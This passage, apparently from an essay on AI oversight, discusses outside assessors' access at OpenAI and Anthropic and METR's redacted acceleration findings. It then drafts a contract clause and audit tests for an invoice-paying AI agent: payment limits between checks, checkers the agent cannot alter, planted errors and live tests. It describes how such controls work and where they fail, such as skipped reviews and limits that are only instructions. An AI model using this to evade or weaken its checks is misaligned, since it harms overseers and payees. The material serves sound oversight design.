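OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused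 to confirm it.

Assessors' access to employees matters for checking agents because employees know which reviews people skip. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed on a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

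The first large result came from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around 15 interviews. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI.

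METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories it announced in October. This may be because the work had begun in August. METR was free to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

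On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a British parliamentary committee's request for the full report. In the letter, White argues that the missing information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. These concerns carry some weight against publishing the evidence, but much less against showing it to a public body in confidence.

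The access was still worth having because it exposed a difference that outsiders couldn't have found. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration of its research at less than a factor of two. The private version said a factor above two was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

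Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence to restrain Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR discloses connections that might require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

METR's record is a partial answer. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. But METR's ability to criticize Anthropic doesn't give it authority over the company. Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas a company can end access it grants voluntarily. For example, Ruberry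 (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to British testers.

A law could make the access permanent and give a regulator the unredacted findings. At OpenAI, Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is not a public authority. The law should also specify what the evaluators measure. METR's November report was about the speed of research, which doesn't show how many errors get past review. METR's planned test of OpenAI's monitoring systems is closer to what a regulator would need.

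### A model clause for the invoice agent

A contract can be much more specific than a law. Suppose the invented company pays invoices for a sister company, which wants protection. The clause below is a starting point, not legal advice, and all its figures are invented. "Payment" means one transfer to one account, so the company can't count a batch of a hundred transfers as one payment.

1. **Limit.** The agent may make no more than 100 payments, and run for no more than two hours, after the last completed independent check. At either limit, the payment program stops sending money until a checker completes the next one.
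2. **Approval.** The payment program sends money only if a checker that the agent can't change has approved that exact amount and account. A person must also approve the first payment to any new or changed account.
3. **Catch rate.** Every quarter, an outside tester plants 60 wrong payments, including kinds that past checks missed. The checks must catch at least 49.
4. **Longer runs.** The company may raise the limits only with the customer's consent and after 45 runs at the present length without a serious failure. After any change to the model, tools or permissions, the original limits apply again.
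5. **Records.** The payment program, not the agent, records every payment, approval and check, the model's version, and the time of each. The company keeps these records for a year and gives the auditor direct access.
6. **Notice.** Within 24 hours of finding a wrong payment, the company tells the customer and any supplier who has lost money. The notice states when the error happened as well as when somebody found it.
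7. **Loss.** The company compensates the customer and the supplier for the loss, even if a person approved the payment. The supplier may enforce this paragraph.

The last sentence of paragraph 7 gives a right to someone who didn't sign the contract. English law allows this if the contract says so, but other countries' rules differ. Paragraph 1 stays useful when the agent speeds up, because the agent then reaches the payment limit before the time limit.

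### How an auditor would test compliance

The auditor should start with the bank's statements, because the company can't edit them. Any payment that appears on a statement but not in the program's records is a breach of paragraph 5. Once the statements and records match, the auditor can use a short script to measure every gap between checks instead of a sample, even with 1,000 checks (four a night for 250 nights).

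The auditor can't tell from the gaps whether anyone looked at the payments. To find out, the auditor can pick 59 checks at random and see whether the records show which invoices and bank details the checker opened, and for how long. If all 59 are sound, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the checks were done without looking at the payments.

The auditor has to run two tests on the working system, using small sums. In the first, the auditor has the checker skip a check without warning the people who run the agent. Payments should stop at the limit, and if they continue, the limit is only an instruction. In the second, the auditor changes the account number on an approved payment, and the program should refuse to send it.

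Paragraph 3 sets the pass mark at 49 out of 60 because a checker that catches only 70% of errors has a 3% chance of reaching it, so a pass is good evidence of a higher rate. However, adequate checkers can fail. One that catches 80% of errors would pass only 45% of the time, while one that catches 90% would pass more than 98% of the time. A company that wants to pass reliably therefore needs a check well above the minimum, and the customer should expect to pay for it.

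Finally, for every real error from the quarter, the auditor records when the agent made the payment, when somebody found the mistake and when the company sent the notice. A company could take six weeks to find each error and then send the notice within an hour. It would comply with paragraph 6, but the customer would have good reason to ask for a different check.
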